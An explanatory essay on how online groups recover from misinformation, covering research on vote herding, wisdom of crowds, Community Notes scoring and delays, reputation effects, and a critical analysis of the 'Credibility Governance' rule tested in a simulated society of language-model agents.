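In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave a single upvote to some of the 101,281 comments posted on a Reddit-like news site over five months, a downvote to others, and no vote to the rest. Readers then viewed the comments more than 10 million times and rated them more than 308,000 times, according to Live Science's *Why Positive Online Ratings Hold Surprising Sway*. The planted upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average. The downvote had no lasting effect because it drew upvotes as well as further downvotes.

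An early upvote could raise scores by attracting people who like to upvote, or by changing how the same people vote. In the post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) reports little evidence that the planted votes attracted different kinds of voters, and some evidence that they changed opinions. If votes on factual claims work the same way, a campaign could inflate a false post more easily than it could bury a correction. However, the experiment measured votes on comments, not whether anyone believed them.

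Automated accounts can easily supply such early votes. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, a 2025 study, found that people interacting with bots still choose things mainly because those things are popular.

### When seeing other people's estimates helps a group

The average of many independent guesses is often close to the truth because people's errors cancel out. Social influence can weaken this effect, called the wisdom of crowds, by making the errors similar. A group's average has a squared error equal to

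average squared error of the individuals − diversity,

where diversity is the variance of the guesses. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess before and after seeing one another's answers:

| | Guesses | Average | Average individual error (squared) | Diversity | Error of the average (squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60, 100, 170 | 110 | 2,167 | 2,067 | 100 |
| After | 104, 110, 116 | 110 | 124 | 24 | 100 |

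The individuals are much more accurate afterwards, but the group's average is no better. An outsider would also be more likely to be misled, because the guesses now agree closely and the truth lies outside their range.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, found that seeing other people's estimates sharply reduced the diversity of a group's answers without significantly improving its accuracy. In their experiment, 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, answered six factual questions five times each, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. They were paid for good estimates, not for agreeing with others. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing. Seeing others' estimates also left the truth nearer the edge of the range of guesses and made the students more confident. After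 a shock, people who have converged by seeing one another's opinions may therefore be harder to correct, even though they have gained no new evidence.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reached a more hopeful result in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. They randomly assigned people to networks of 40, where they answered alone and then revised their answers after seeing those of their contacts. A control group revised without seeing anyone's answers. The group's estimate reliably became more accurate in decentralised networks, where everyone had equal influence, but was more likely to get worse in centralised networks, where a few people had much more influence than the rest. This fits the averaging models, in which a group goes wrong if a few members dominate it.

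The advantage of decentralised networks depends on the kind of question. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those by Lorenz and colleagues and by Becker and colleagues. Decentralised influence gave smaller errors when first guesses followed a symmetrical bell curve, but centralised influence did better when a few guesses were far too high. Those guesses distort an average, whereas a randomly chosen central person is unlikely to have made one. In the Zurich experiment, for example, the average first guess for the number of murders was 838, while the median was 170 and the true figure was 198.

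A misinformation shock, by contrast, pushes many people's estimates in the same direction. Averaging can't remove an error that most people share, and a randomly chosen central person would probably share it too. Participants in these experiments also received no new evidence between rounds, so the results show how well groups pool what they already know, but not how quickly they respond to a correction.

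### When public agreement outlasts private belief

People may follow a crowd because they think it knows better or because they feel uncomfortable disagreeing with it. *A normative theory of luck* uses this distinction to explain how the beliefs people express can differ from the ones they hold. Discomfort can keep a false claim dominant in public after most people have privately stopped believing it.

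Suppose that after the false report, 90 out of 100 residents say in public that the water is unsafe. Laboratory tests then convince 70 of them that it is safe, so 80 people now privately accept the truth. But the 70 will say so only if at least 30 others already do, and only 10 do, so the public count stays at 90 to 10. Someone who measured belief from posts would conclude that the group was stuck in the false belief, while an anonymous poll would show that it had mostly recovered.

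More laboratory tests wouldn't help, because most residents already accept the results and need to learn that others do too. If the poll were published, or if 20 of the 70 agreed to speak together, the remaining 50 would follow. Public agreement of this kind is therefore sturdier than an ordinary cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues likewise contrast fragile cascades with the economist Timur Kuran's models, in which people who break with the majority suffer for it and the majority view is much more robust.

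In experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch in the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched another line after hearing five to eight actors give the same wrong answer. According to van de Rijt, participants gave that wrong answer 37% of the time, but only 9% of the time when one other person had given the right answer. But participants could see the lines for themselves, so that person didn't have to convince them of anything.

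Riazi and Livan (2023), in *Public and private beliefs under disinformation in social networks*, modelled the gap between private and public belief in networks of about 100 simulated people, including "conspirators" who kept promoting a false claim. The gap was largest when conspirators made up 10% to 15% of the group. Almost everyone learned the truth when there were fewer conspirators, while the false claim prevailed in both private and public belief when there were many more. Adding "debunkers", who always promoted the truth, raised belief in it, but the gap peaked when there were as many debunkers as conspirators.

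However, this model doesn't describe hidden doubt. Its simulated people announce a belief just after taking in their own evidence, then form a private belief by averaging what their neighbours announced. The conspirators therefore tend to make private beliefs less accurate than public ones, the opposite of the situation in the town.

### Corrections from other users

In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) tested replies that dispute false social media posts, with 1,000 people each in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Participants saw nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. One group saw the posts without comments, another saw short user comments debunking four of the false posts, and a third saw the same comments with a preview of a news organisation's fact-check. Participants rated how accurate each claim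 was and how likely they were to share the post on four-point scales from 0 to 3.

The corrections lowered these ratings by 0.07 to 0.17 points in Brazil and India and by 0.01 to 0.07 in the United Kingdom. Only two of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant, both for comments with a fact-check in India. The largest effect on belief, 0.16 points, equals about 5 points on a 100-point scale. That is half the average effect of the PolitiFact fact-checks in the 2020 US election experiments, although the claims and audiences were different. British participants' ratings had little room to fall, since their average without a correction was already below "not very accurate".

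Adding a fact-check did not make the comments significantly more effective, though participants couldn't click on the fact-checks. The comments also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the uncorrected posts were, so the study found no sign of an implied truth effect. The study didn't measure participants' beliefs again later, so it doesn't show how long these small effects last.

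One dissenting voice mattered much more in Asch's experiments than a stranger's short comment did for Facebook users reading about COVID-19, probably because Asch's participants already knew the right answer and needed only the courage to say it. The Facebook users needed a reason to change their minds, and a short comment is a weak one. Altay and colleagues expect more from systems such as Community Notes, which use ratings from many users to select corrections and display them prominently. They cite studies that found these notes reduce the spread of false posts if the raters are politically balanced.

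### When popularity speeds correction and when it slows it

van de Rijt argues that wrong majorities usually correct themselves. A false claim can keep its lead only if the next person chooses it with a probability at least as high as its share so far. Suppose 15% of people would choose the false claim on their own, but by chance 95% of the early choosers did. If later people give equal weight to their own judgement and to the crowd, 55% of them choose it. Its overall share then falls, so the people after them choose it less often still. In van de Rijt's own experiment, which ran for much longer than earlier ones, the better option eventually won every trial.

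Correction can still be extremely slow. If each person gives popularity a weight w and their own judgement a weight 1 − w, then after n choices

gap between the false claim's share and 15% is proportional to 1/n^(1 − w).

If 19 of the first 20 people chose the false claim, it loses its majority, on average, after the following number of choices:

| Weight on popularity (w) | Total number of choices |
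|---|---|
| 0 | 46 |
| 0.5 | about 105 |
| 0.9 | about 80,000 |
| 1 | never |

The delay comes largely from counting every past choice. If people saw only the 20 most recent choices, even those who gave popularity a weight of 0.9 would abandon the false claim after about 90 more choices instead of 80,000. A count of recent opinions therefore allows faster recovery than a running total of likes, because it reflects new evidence sooner.

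Ranking slows recovery further. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes how social news sites place highly rated items where more people see them, which brings them more votes. A correction starts with no votes, so few people may see it. Van de Rijt's argument depends on people being able to see the less popular option as easily as the popular one, which is often untrue on such sites. For this reason, the simulations in *Credibility Governance* include an upvote-based system for comparison.

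Popularity speeds correction when the people who see new evidence first can show their choices to everyone else. This works best if those people judge the evidence independently and can easily disagree with the majority.

Recovery also depends on what people would believe without the crowd. Van de Rijt defines the better option as the one that at least half of people would choose on their own, which may not be the true one. If a shock has shifted most people's private judgement towards a false claim, self-correction will lead the group back to that claim, even after a popular correction has briefly put the truth ahead.

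## How reputation changes recovery among people

A like counts the same whether it comes from a water engineer or from someone who repeats every rumour, but when people take reputation into account, they give more influence to those with a good record. Reputation can help a group recover from a misinformation shock by deterring people from spreading false claims, which would damage their standing, and by shifting influence towards those who have usually been right. This shift can make a large difference. In the learning model with water tests, the group recovered much faster when the people who read the tests had more influence.

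### How reputation deters falsehoods

*How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025) explains how reputation deters false claims using costly-signalling theory, which biologists developed to explain why animals' signals are usually honest. Some sparrows have a patch of feathers that signals how well they fight. When other birds discover that a patch is misleading, they harass or exclude its owner, so a false signal doesn't benefit the bird. People punish false claims by trusting the speaker less, and gossip spreads the bad reputation to those who never heard the claim. People also reward reliable informants with status. A confident claim persuades more people but damages the speaker's reputation more if it turns out to be false.

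In simplified form, the deterrent works if

chance of being caught × loss of standing > gain from spreading the claim.

Suppose a resident would gain 5 points of standing from the attention that a false rumour about the town's water brings, and would lose 20 if caught. If neighbours catch 40% of false rumours, the expected loss is 8 points, so the resident does better to stay quiet. If they catch only 10%, the expected loss is 2 points, so the resident gains by spreading the rumour.

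Social media change all of these quantities. A repost takes one click and lets people deny responsibility. When an interviewer challenged Donald Trump about invented crime statistics he had retweeted, he replied, "All it was is a retweet." Likes and follower counts may increase what people gain by spreading a popular falsehood, though Marsili notes that nobody has tested this directly. Anonymous users have no reputation to lose, and a publisher can abandon a discredited website and keep publishing on others. Mike Adams, an American, ran a network of more than 400 sites.

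Other features strengthen the deterrent. Posts are often permanent and searchable, so a false claim is easier to trace than a remark in a bar. Reposts and anonymous claims probably also persuade fewer people. Wikipedia relies on anonymous and pseudonymous contributors, but it stays reliable because other contributors check their work.

Reputation can also reward falsehood. In a community of people who think the Earth is flat, a member who shares "proof" of it gains standing. Some people even repeat claims that outsiders find absurd, because losing outsiders' respect demonstrates loyalty to the group. After a shock has convinced most of a group, the same incentive works against recovery, since the first member to accept the correction risks looking disloyal. This may be one reason belief in election fraud barely declined among Trump supporters. Reputation therefore deters false claims only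 if speakers want the respect of people who care whether claims are true.

Marsili's account is mainly theoretical, but some evidence supports it. Marsili cites experiments by Ceylan, Anderson and Wood in which rewards for accuracy led people to share a larger proportion of true headlines, even after the rewards stopped. Twitter removed 70,000 users with a record of spreading misinformation after the attack on the US Capitol in early 2021, and less misinformation circulated afterward. The researchers who studied the removal could not fully separate its effect from that of the attack.

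### How quickly groups learn whom to follow

*Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues, 2020) is the best experimental test of whether people shift their attention to better-informed members of their group. It reports two online experiments, with 719 and 702 participants in groups of 12. In each of 20 rounds, participants estimated the correlation between two variables from a scatter plot and earned more for better estimates.

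Everyone in a group saw plots with the same true correlation, but some plots were much harder to read because they had few points, outliers or a curved pattern. Each person's plots stayed at the same difficulty for ten rounds. At round 11 the researchers reshuffled the difficulty levels without telling anyone, so well-informed people could become badly informed. The new levels lasted until the end.

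In the group conditions, each round went as follows:

1. Each person made an estimate alone.
2. They saw the estimates of the people they were connected to, up to three of them, and could revise their own while watching the others revise theirs.
3. They submitted a final answer and, in most conditions, received feedback on accuracy.
4. In the conditions with a changeable network, they chose whom to follow in the next round.

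In the first experiment, some people worked alone, some had three fixed neighbours, and some could change whom they followed. Everyone received feedback. In the second, everyone except those working alone could change whom they followed, and they saw either no scores, only their own score, or everybody's scores.

| Comparison | Individual error, all rounds | Group error, all rounds | Individual error, rounds 6–10 and 16–20 | Group error, rounds 6–10 and 16–20 |
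|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changeable network instead of a fixed one | −17% | −18% | −36% | −40% |
| Own score instead of no scores | −7% (not significant) | −11% (not significant) | −21% | −29% |
| Everybody's scores instead of own score | −20% | −16% | −32% | −29% |

Almaatouq and colleagues treated rounds 6–10 and 16–20 as the periods in which groups had adapted, so adaptation took roughly five rounds, both at the start and after the shock. This is only an estimate because they chose the periods themselves and did not report exactly when groups regained their earlier accuracy. The changeable network lowered individual error, measured on the correlation scale, by 0.038 over all 20 rounds and by 0.053 in the adapted periods. Its advantage was therefore only about 0.02 in the other ten rounds, when people were still finding out whom to follow.

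An earlier version of the paper, *The Wisdom of the Network* (2018), reports that groups that received feedback and could change their network reduced their error over the rounds, relative to people working alone, both before and after the reshuffle, while groups with fixed networks did not. Individuals who saw no scores became slightly worse over the rounds after the reshuffle, but this result was only marginally significant.

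The researchers also measured how concentrated the networks were, from 0 if everyone had equally many followers to 1 if everyone followed the same person. Networks averaged 0.58 before the shock and 0.53 in the four rounds after it. While looking for better-informed people, participants seem to have loosened their old ties only a little. But the measure doesn't show who was at the centre, so a group could have replaced its leaders without concentration changing much.

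The correlation between a person's accuracy and number of followers was 0.62 when people could see everybody's scores, 0.30 when they saw only their own and 0.20 when they saw none. Copying the best member doesn't explain all of the improvement, since even the best members benefited from the group. People also tended to keep their own estimates when these were accurate and give way to others when they were not. The average answer of a group whose members could change whom they followed had 16% lower error than the best of 12 people working alone.

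This experiment is close to a best case for reputation. The shock changed who was well informed but did not spread a false claim, and participants learned the correct answer within moments. In simulations of similar groups, the advantage shrank as the researchers made feedback on other people's performance noisier, until the groups did no better than a crowd of independent people. Voters and parents rarely get such clear feedback on claims about election fraud or vaccine safety.

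### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes is a system for correcting posts on the social network X. X, then called Twitter, launched it in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Contributors write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system has no set of known correct answers to check the notes against. X shows a note to the public only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

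Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, describe the core of the scoring. The ratings count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and the algorithm looks for the values that best fit

rating = μ + h_u + i_n + f_u × g_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings, and h_u is how generous rater u is with all notes. The rater's position on a scale of viewpoints is f_u, which the algorithm infers only from how people have rated other notes, and g_n is how much note n appeals to one end of that scale. The remainder, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for everyone's viewpoint. X shows the note if i_n is at least 0.40.

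Suppose 80 raters are at one end of the scale (f = 1) and 20 are at the other (f = −1). They are equally generous (h = 0), and μ is 0.2.

| | Average rating from the 80 | Average rating from the 20 | Overall average | i_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | no |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | yes |

Note A has a higher average, but the algorithm attributes much of its support to the raters' viewpoint. The real algorithm also pulls all these values towards zero, so a note with few ratings needs stronger support than this example suggests.

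Under a simple majority vote, the larger political camp could decide which notes appear. Research cited by Alimohammadi and colleagues found that contributors rate notes by people on their own side as more helpful. Agreement between people who usually disagree is better evidence that a note is accurate, because they are less likely to share a bias. It isn't proof, since both sides can share a mistake and raters judge helpfulness rather than accuracy.

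On Community Notes, a contributor's record affects whether they can write notes and how much their ratings count. Since September 2022, contributors have had a "rating impact", which rises when their rating matches a note's final status and falls when it doesn't. Newcomers need a minimum rating impact before they can write notes, and writers lose that right if at least three of their last five notes end up rated not helpful. According to *Contributor scores*, a 2024 page of the Community Notes documentation, the algorithm scores notes a second time using only ratings from contributors who have made at least ten ratings and have a helpfulness score of at least 0.66.

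### Corrections that arrive after the post has spread

Notes usually appear many hours after the post. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025) studied 1.8 million notes and found that posts received their first helpful note after a median of 15.3 hours and an average of 65.7 hours. For posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before somebody wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before the note received a verdict.

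Posts spread much faster than community notes appear. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a study by Chuai and colleagues in which the median delay before a note appeared was 18.1 hours, while posts had received half of their reposts after 6.25 hours on average. If the rate of reposting halved every 6.25 hours, 87% of a post's reposts would come before a note with the median delay.

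Most notes are never published. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that 88.5% of notes remained at "needs more ratings", and *Beyond the Crowd* reports a similar 87.9% for health notes. Many of these notes were not corrections the public needed, because contributors also write notes to argue that a post doesn't need one. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues' figures imply that only about one in ten posts with a proposed note ended up with a published one.

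Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimated the effect of notes on 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 16.9% received a note. Reposts were 46.1% lower after the note appeared, but only 11.6% lower over the post's whole life. The two figures imply that, without the note, about a quarter of the reposts would have come after the time it appeared. That is more than the 13% in the calculation with a fixed half-life, perhaps because reposting slows gradually. These figures are from the February 2025 preprint, and PNAS, which published the study, issued a correction to it in March 2026.

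The effect on all the posts for which somebody proposed a note is roughly

share of posts that get a note × reduction for each of them = 0.169 × 0.116 = 0.02.

If posts with and without notes spread equally widely, Community Notes prevented about 2% of reposts. This may explain why the earlier study *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that introducing the system reduced overall engagement with misleading posts.

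Notes can fall even further behind during a misinformation shock. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* found that only 10% of a sample of widely shared false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024 received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. People who saw a claim before its note appeared may never see the correction, so notes seem better at limiting further exposure than at correcting the beliefs of people already misled.

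*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2% of displayed notes (13,202) later disappeared, and that notes on health and politics were especially likely to. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings, with data on political divisions in 13 countries. They concluded that the scoring rule, which requires agreement across viewpoints, leaves too much polarising content without a note. Politically divisive false claims are therefore among the hardest for the system to correct.

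Public notes seem to affect authors who care about their standing. The University of Rochester reports that authors were 32% more likely to delete posts with a public correction note than posts whose notes only contributors could see. The effect appeared in two separate study periods. The finding supports Marsili's account, although deleting a post after it has spread is different from never publishing it, and the note disappears with the post.

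### Faster and reusable notes

Several changes could shorten the delay. X now lets AI programs submit notes, which human contributors still rate. In a field test that Arora and colleagues cite, contributors rated notes by language models more positively than human-written notes on the same posts. Raters' time then becomes the main bottleneck. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, which prioritizes notes on recent and viral posts in its rating queue.

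Notes could also help against rebounds, because a claim that returns may already have a correction. Arora and colleagues took 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X and found 140 of them on Bluesky, in 916 posts. For 48% of these posts, a helpful note already existed when the post appeared, so the correction could have been immediate. For the rest, the median wait would have been about half a day. But when an automated system matched notes to new posts, only 73% of its matches were right, so a platform that used it without human checks would put many notes on posts they don't fit.

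### When an old reputation slows recovery

A good record is useful only while the conditions that produced it last. Suppose an expert has been right in 90 of 100 judgements, while a colleague is right 70% of the time. The facts then change, but the expert still relies on the old ones and is now right only half the time. If people judge both by their whole record, the colleague overtakes the expert only after another 100 judgements, compared with 10 if people consider only the last 20.

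However, a short memory makes reputation more sensitive to luck. Over 20 judgements, luck typically moves the record of someone who is right 70% of the time by about 10 percentage points, compared with less than 5 over 100. Almaatouq and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulated networks. Those that changed quickly did better when shocks were frequent, while slower ones eventually made smaller errors when shocks were rare.

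The problem is worse if a record measures agreement instead of accuracy. A Community Notes contributor who notices new evidence before others do may rate a note differently from its eventual status and lose influence as a result. Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for signs that contributors began to conform after Community Notes introduced the rating impact score. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who stayed there moved closer to the centre. Contributors who were active before the change shifted further than those who joined afterwards. Controversial topics also attracted relatively few notes after the change.

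Among 1,202 contributors who were active before and after the change, the correlation between how well a note suited their viewpoint and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. They may have been conforming by guessing what the majority would say, or they may have become less partisan, which is what the designers of Community Notes would want. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter could also have contributed, since it happened in October 2022, when the researchers' "after" period begins.

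Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting contributors by their consistency instead. Their method predicts each rating from the note, the rater's generosity and the rater's viewpoint, then measures the variance of the rater's actual ratings around those predictions. A rater's weight is one divided by this variance, so halving the typical deviation quadruples the weight. Someone who regularly disagrees with the majority can keep their influence. The method predicted new ratings better than the algorithm X was using, but this doesn't show that it is better at identifying the truth. The reputation rule in *Credibility Governance* is also meant to let influence follow the evidence as it changes.

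### Spending a good reputation

People can also build a good record and then use it to spread a falsehood. Marsili's deterrent depends on the speaker wanting to keep their reputation, so it is weakest when one successful lie is worth more to them than the trust it destroys. Someone could run an account that reports local news accurately for two years, then publish an invented quotation just before an election and have no further use for the account's reputation.

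When the threshold is fixed, a contributor with a good record can make many bad ratings and still meet it. If the helpfulness score in Community Notes were simply the share of a contributor's ratings that matched the final status, someone with 95 matches out of 100 could make 43 bad ratings in a row before falling below 0.66. The real score is more complicated, and X excludes some ratings so that people can't build a record by rating old notes.

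Journalists have documented simpler attacks. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and gained "helpful" status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its more than 160,000 followers on Telegram, a messaging app, to rate the note as unhelpful. About a day later, the note lost its status. The reporters found at least 20 similar requests from this channel and another. They don't establish how many followers complied, but a small number could be enough. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of genuinely helpful notes and was very sensitive to biased raters.

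### Newcomers who are right

A shock about an unfamiliar subject may bring in people who know it well but have no record. A water engineer who joins Community Notes to correct the rumour about the town has to build up a record by rating other people's notes before writing one. The second round of scoring also ignores the engineer's ratings until they have made ten. By then the rumour may have stopped spreading.

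These rules protect the system from people who open new accounts to manipulate it, so X can't simply drop them. They also leave much of the work to established contributors. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that the most active 10% of writers wrote 58% of all notes, although contributions have become more evenly spread since late 2023. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a history of the system's first four years, cites evidence that publishing a first-time contributor's note makes that person more likely to stay. Most notes are never published, so many newcomers don't get this encouragement.

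## A reputation rule tested on a simulated shock

A reputation system can fail because an old record is out of date, or because a newcomer who is right has no record yet. *Credibility Governance*, a rule that He and colleagues published in March 2026, is meant to avoid both problems by giving everyone the same reputation at the start and revising it every round. It gives more influence to people whose chosen opinion is gaining support, rather than comparing claims with known facts, which are rarely available soon after a shock. He and colleagues tested the rule in POLIS, a simulated society of language-model agents, and report that the group recovered from a misinformation shock faster than under three other systems.

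### The simulated society

The main experiments simulate 100 agents for 30 rounds, and the results are averages over 10 runs. In every round, each agent backs one of two "topics", one true and one false. At the start, 70 agents believe in the false topic and 30 in the true one. Ten of those 30 have very stable beliefs, and the other 90 agents are open to persuasion.

A topic in POLIS is less like a rumour than like a research programme. Each topic accumulates "physical progress", which stands for evidence from the world and serves as the truth signal. Progress depends partly on support, much as research depends on funding:

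| Progress so far (π) | Progress added in a round, apart from random noise |
|---|---|
| below 2 | none |
| 2 to 5 | (v + 0.8r) × (1 − π/M) |
| 5 or more | 0.4r × (1 − π/M) |

Here r is the topic's share of the group's support. The natural speed v is 1.0 for the true topic and 0.8 for the false one, and the ceiling M is 10 for the true topic and 8 for the false one. The true topic therefore progresses faster if both have equal support, but not always otherwise. If both have reached a progress of 2, the formula gives:

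| Support for the true topic | Progress of the true topic | Progress of the false topic |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 1.12 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 1.25 | 0.78 |

At the starting split of 30% support for the true topic and 70% for the false one, the evidence slightly favours the false topic. It favours the true topic only when that topic has more than about 32% of the support. Once both topics reach 5, this threshold rises to about 43% because the natural speeds drop out of the formula. A large enough majority can therefore make the evidence favour the false topic. That could happen with rival technologies, but not with a question such as whether a town's water is safe, because people's beliefs don't change the water.

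### One round of the rule

Each round goes through these steps:

1. Every agent gets a reading of each topic's progress. The reading includes a random error and is inflated by 0.2 times the topic's social signal, Θ, so a topic that is gaining popularity looks slightly better supported by evidence than it is.
2. Every agent backs a topic with some confidence, α, which starts at 0.5.
3. The rule calculates each agent's influence from that confidence and the agent's credibility, c, which starts at 1:

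   influence = α × e^(2c)

4. Each topic's support, r, follows from the influence of the agents behind it, and the topics make progress.
5. The rule updates each topic's social signal. If q is the average credibility of the topic's backers,

   new Θ = 0.6 × old Θ + 0.4 × [(change in r) × q − g × B]

6. The rule updates the credibility of each agent according to the topic that agent now backs:

   new c = old c + 0.1 × (new Θ − old Θ) × e^(−0.5r)

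In step 5, B is the anti-bubble penalty and g is its weight. The penalty is meant to hold back a topic that grows quickly because people with little credibility rush to it:

B = S × (1 − q)

S lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when support is growing faster. The factor e^(−0.5r) in step 6 is 0.95 for a topic with 10% of the support and 0.64 for one with 90%, so backing a topic before it becomes popular earns more credibility.

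The printed parameters allow a worked example, which is a calculation from the formulas rather than a result from the simulations. Suppose that support for the true topic rises from 0.3 to 0.5 in the first round. Everyone still has a credibility of 1, so q is 1 and the penalty is zero. The signal becomes 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The credibility of an agent backing the true topic rises by 0.1 × 0.08 × e^(−0.25), or about 0.006, and the agent's influence rises by about 1.25%. Now suppose that support stays at 0.5:

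| Round | Support for the true topic | Social signal | Credibility of a backer | Influence compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.080 | 1.0062 | +1.25% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.048 | 1.0037 | +0.75% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.029 | 1.0022 | +0.45% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.017 | 1.0013 | +0.27% |

Backers of the true topic lose 40% of their credibility gain in round 2 and almost all of it within a few more rounds, although nobody has changed sides and the true topic is still progressing faster. This happens because the rule rewards changes in the signal, and the signal fades as soon as support stops growing. Backers of the false topic lose about as much credibility in round 1 as the true topic's backers gain, and they regain it at the same pace.

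### Results against three other systems

He and colleagues compared the rule with three alternatives. In the staking system, modelled on blockchain projects, agents bet on a topic, and their balances grow as it progresses. An agent's influence is its confidence multiplied by its balance. The upvote system makes popular opinions more visible, as social media does. In the third alternative, which has no governance, agents observe the noisy progress and think for themselves.

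When most agents started out backing the false topic, support for the true topic rose steadily to a high level under Credibility Governance. It rose slowly without governance and fell under staking and upvotes. The progress formula may explain why staking failed. At the starting split, the false topic progresses about as fast as the true one, so a bet on it pays about as well, and the 70 agents behind it keep most of the money. Credibility Governance seems to have sped up a correction that was already under way, since these agents tended to find the truth without any reputation rule.

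The shock test gave the same ranking. Credibility Governance had the strongest recovery and the highest final support for the truth. But He and colleagues report this as a chart, without figures for the peak shift, the half-life or the residual belief. They describe the shock only as coming from outside the group and mark its duration with a shaded band, so its strength and what it changed are unclear. If it distorted the agents' readings of progress, the readings would become accurate again as soon as it ended, which could explain much of the recovery. If it changed the agents' beliefs, they would have to be persuaded back, which is a harder test and closer to what happens to people.

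The researchers also removed parts of the rule one at a time:

| Change to the rule | Effect on support for the truth |
|---|---|
| Credibility never changes | much weaker convergence |
| No anti-bubble penalty | more cascades and lower final support |
| No early-mover bonus | slower escape from the false majority |
| Credibility follows a topic's progress instead of its social signal | the least stable convergence of the four |

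The last result is surprising, since progress is the truth signal and the social signal only reflects opinion. He and colleagues attribute it to progress being noisy and slow to appear. It may also arise because both topics make progress in most rounds, so backers of the false topic would gain credibility too. With equal support and a progress of 2, they would earn 80% as much as backers of the true one. The social signal separates the two sides more sharply because one side's gain in support is the other's loss.

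When the researchers varied the noise in the agents' readings, the rule's advantage was largest at intermediate levels. With little noise, agents could find the truth without help, and with extreme noise every system did little better than chance. In the middle range, the rule also reduced lock-in and path dependence and shortened the correction lag.

The measured lag may understate how long a group stayed wrong. He and colleagues treat the evidence as favouring the truth once the true topic's social signal overtakes the false one's. But that signal measures movement of opinion, so the lag may be counted only from when the group has begun to correct itself. A group that stayed wrong for 20 rounds and then corrected itself in three could have a lag of about three rounds. The lock-in rate is also imprecise with 10 runs. If 3 of 10 runs locked in, the true rate could be between about 7% and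 65%.

### Can the formulas explain the shift in influence?

He and colleagues argue that the rule works by moving influence to agents who side with the truth, and their chart shows these agents' share of influence growing over time. That growth is hard to explain through credibility as the printed formulas define it. After the first round of the worked example, an agent backing the true topic has about 2.5% more influence than one backing the false topic. If all 30 agents who began on the true side had this advantage, their share of influence would rise only from 30% to 30.5%.

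Larger shifts in opinion don't help much. Even if support for the truth jumped from 0.3 to 1 in a single round, its backers would gain only about 3.5% in influence, and they would lose most of that afterwards. For 30 agents to match the influence of the other 70 through credibility alone, they would need a credibility lead of 0.42, about 34 times the lead in the example.

The influence could have shifted for other reasons. If the researchers counted everyone backing the true topic, the share would grow just because agents changed sides. Confidence could also matter far more than credibility, since it multiplies influence directly. If the 30 agents became very confident (0.9) and the other 70 less so (0.4), the 30 would hold 49% of the influence even if credibility never changed.

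The parameter list also includes an "inconsistency penalty" of 0.3 for switching topics, but the credibility equation doesn't show how the penalty applies. If it is subtracted directly from an agent's credibility, one switch removes 45% of the agent's influence, far more than any other effect in the worked example would. If all 70 agents who started on the false side switched once, the 30 who were right from the beginning would then hold 44% of the influence. This would explain the chart, but it would also mean that the rule penalizes agents for accepting a correction and not for continuing to back the false topic.

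The anti-bubble penalty, B, raises the same puzzle. Without the switching penalty, the average credibility of a topic's backers would stay within a few hundredths of 1, so B would stay close to zero and become a small bonus when the average rose above 1. Yet removing B reduced final support for the truth. Either credibility varied much more in the simulations than the formulas suggest, or the difference came from chance variation between runs.

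The researchers' chart also suggests that the printed parameters don't fully describe the simulations. Both topics start with no progress, and below 2 their progress changes only by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per round. With these parameters, a topic would have less than one chance in 3,000 of reaching 2 within 30 rounds, but the chart shows the true topic passing through all three stages. The researchers have published their code, so anyone could settle these questions by running it and recording each agent's confidence and credibility separately.

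### Rewarding opinions that gain support

The credibility formula does not depend on which topic is true. Suppose a shock cuts support for the truth from 60% to 30% in one round. The false topic's signal rises to 0.12, and its backers, including those the shock has just converted, gain 1.7% in influence. Agents who held on to the truth lose 2%. These effects are small at these settings, but they reinforce the shock. The same formula helps the recovery once opinion turns back towards the truth, but something else has to start that turn.

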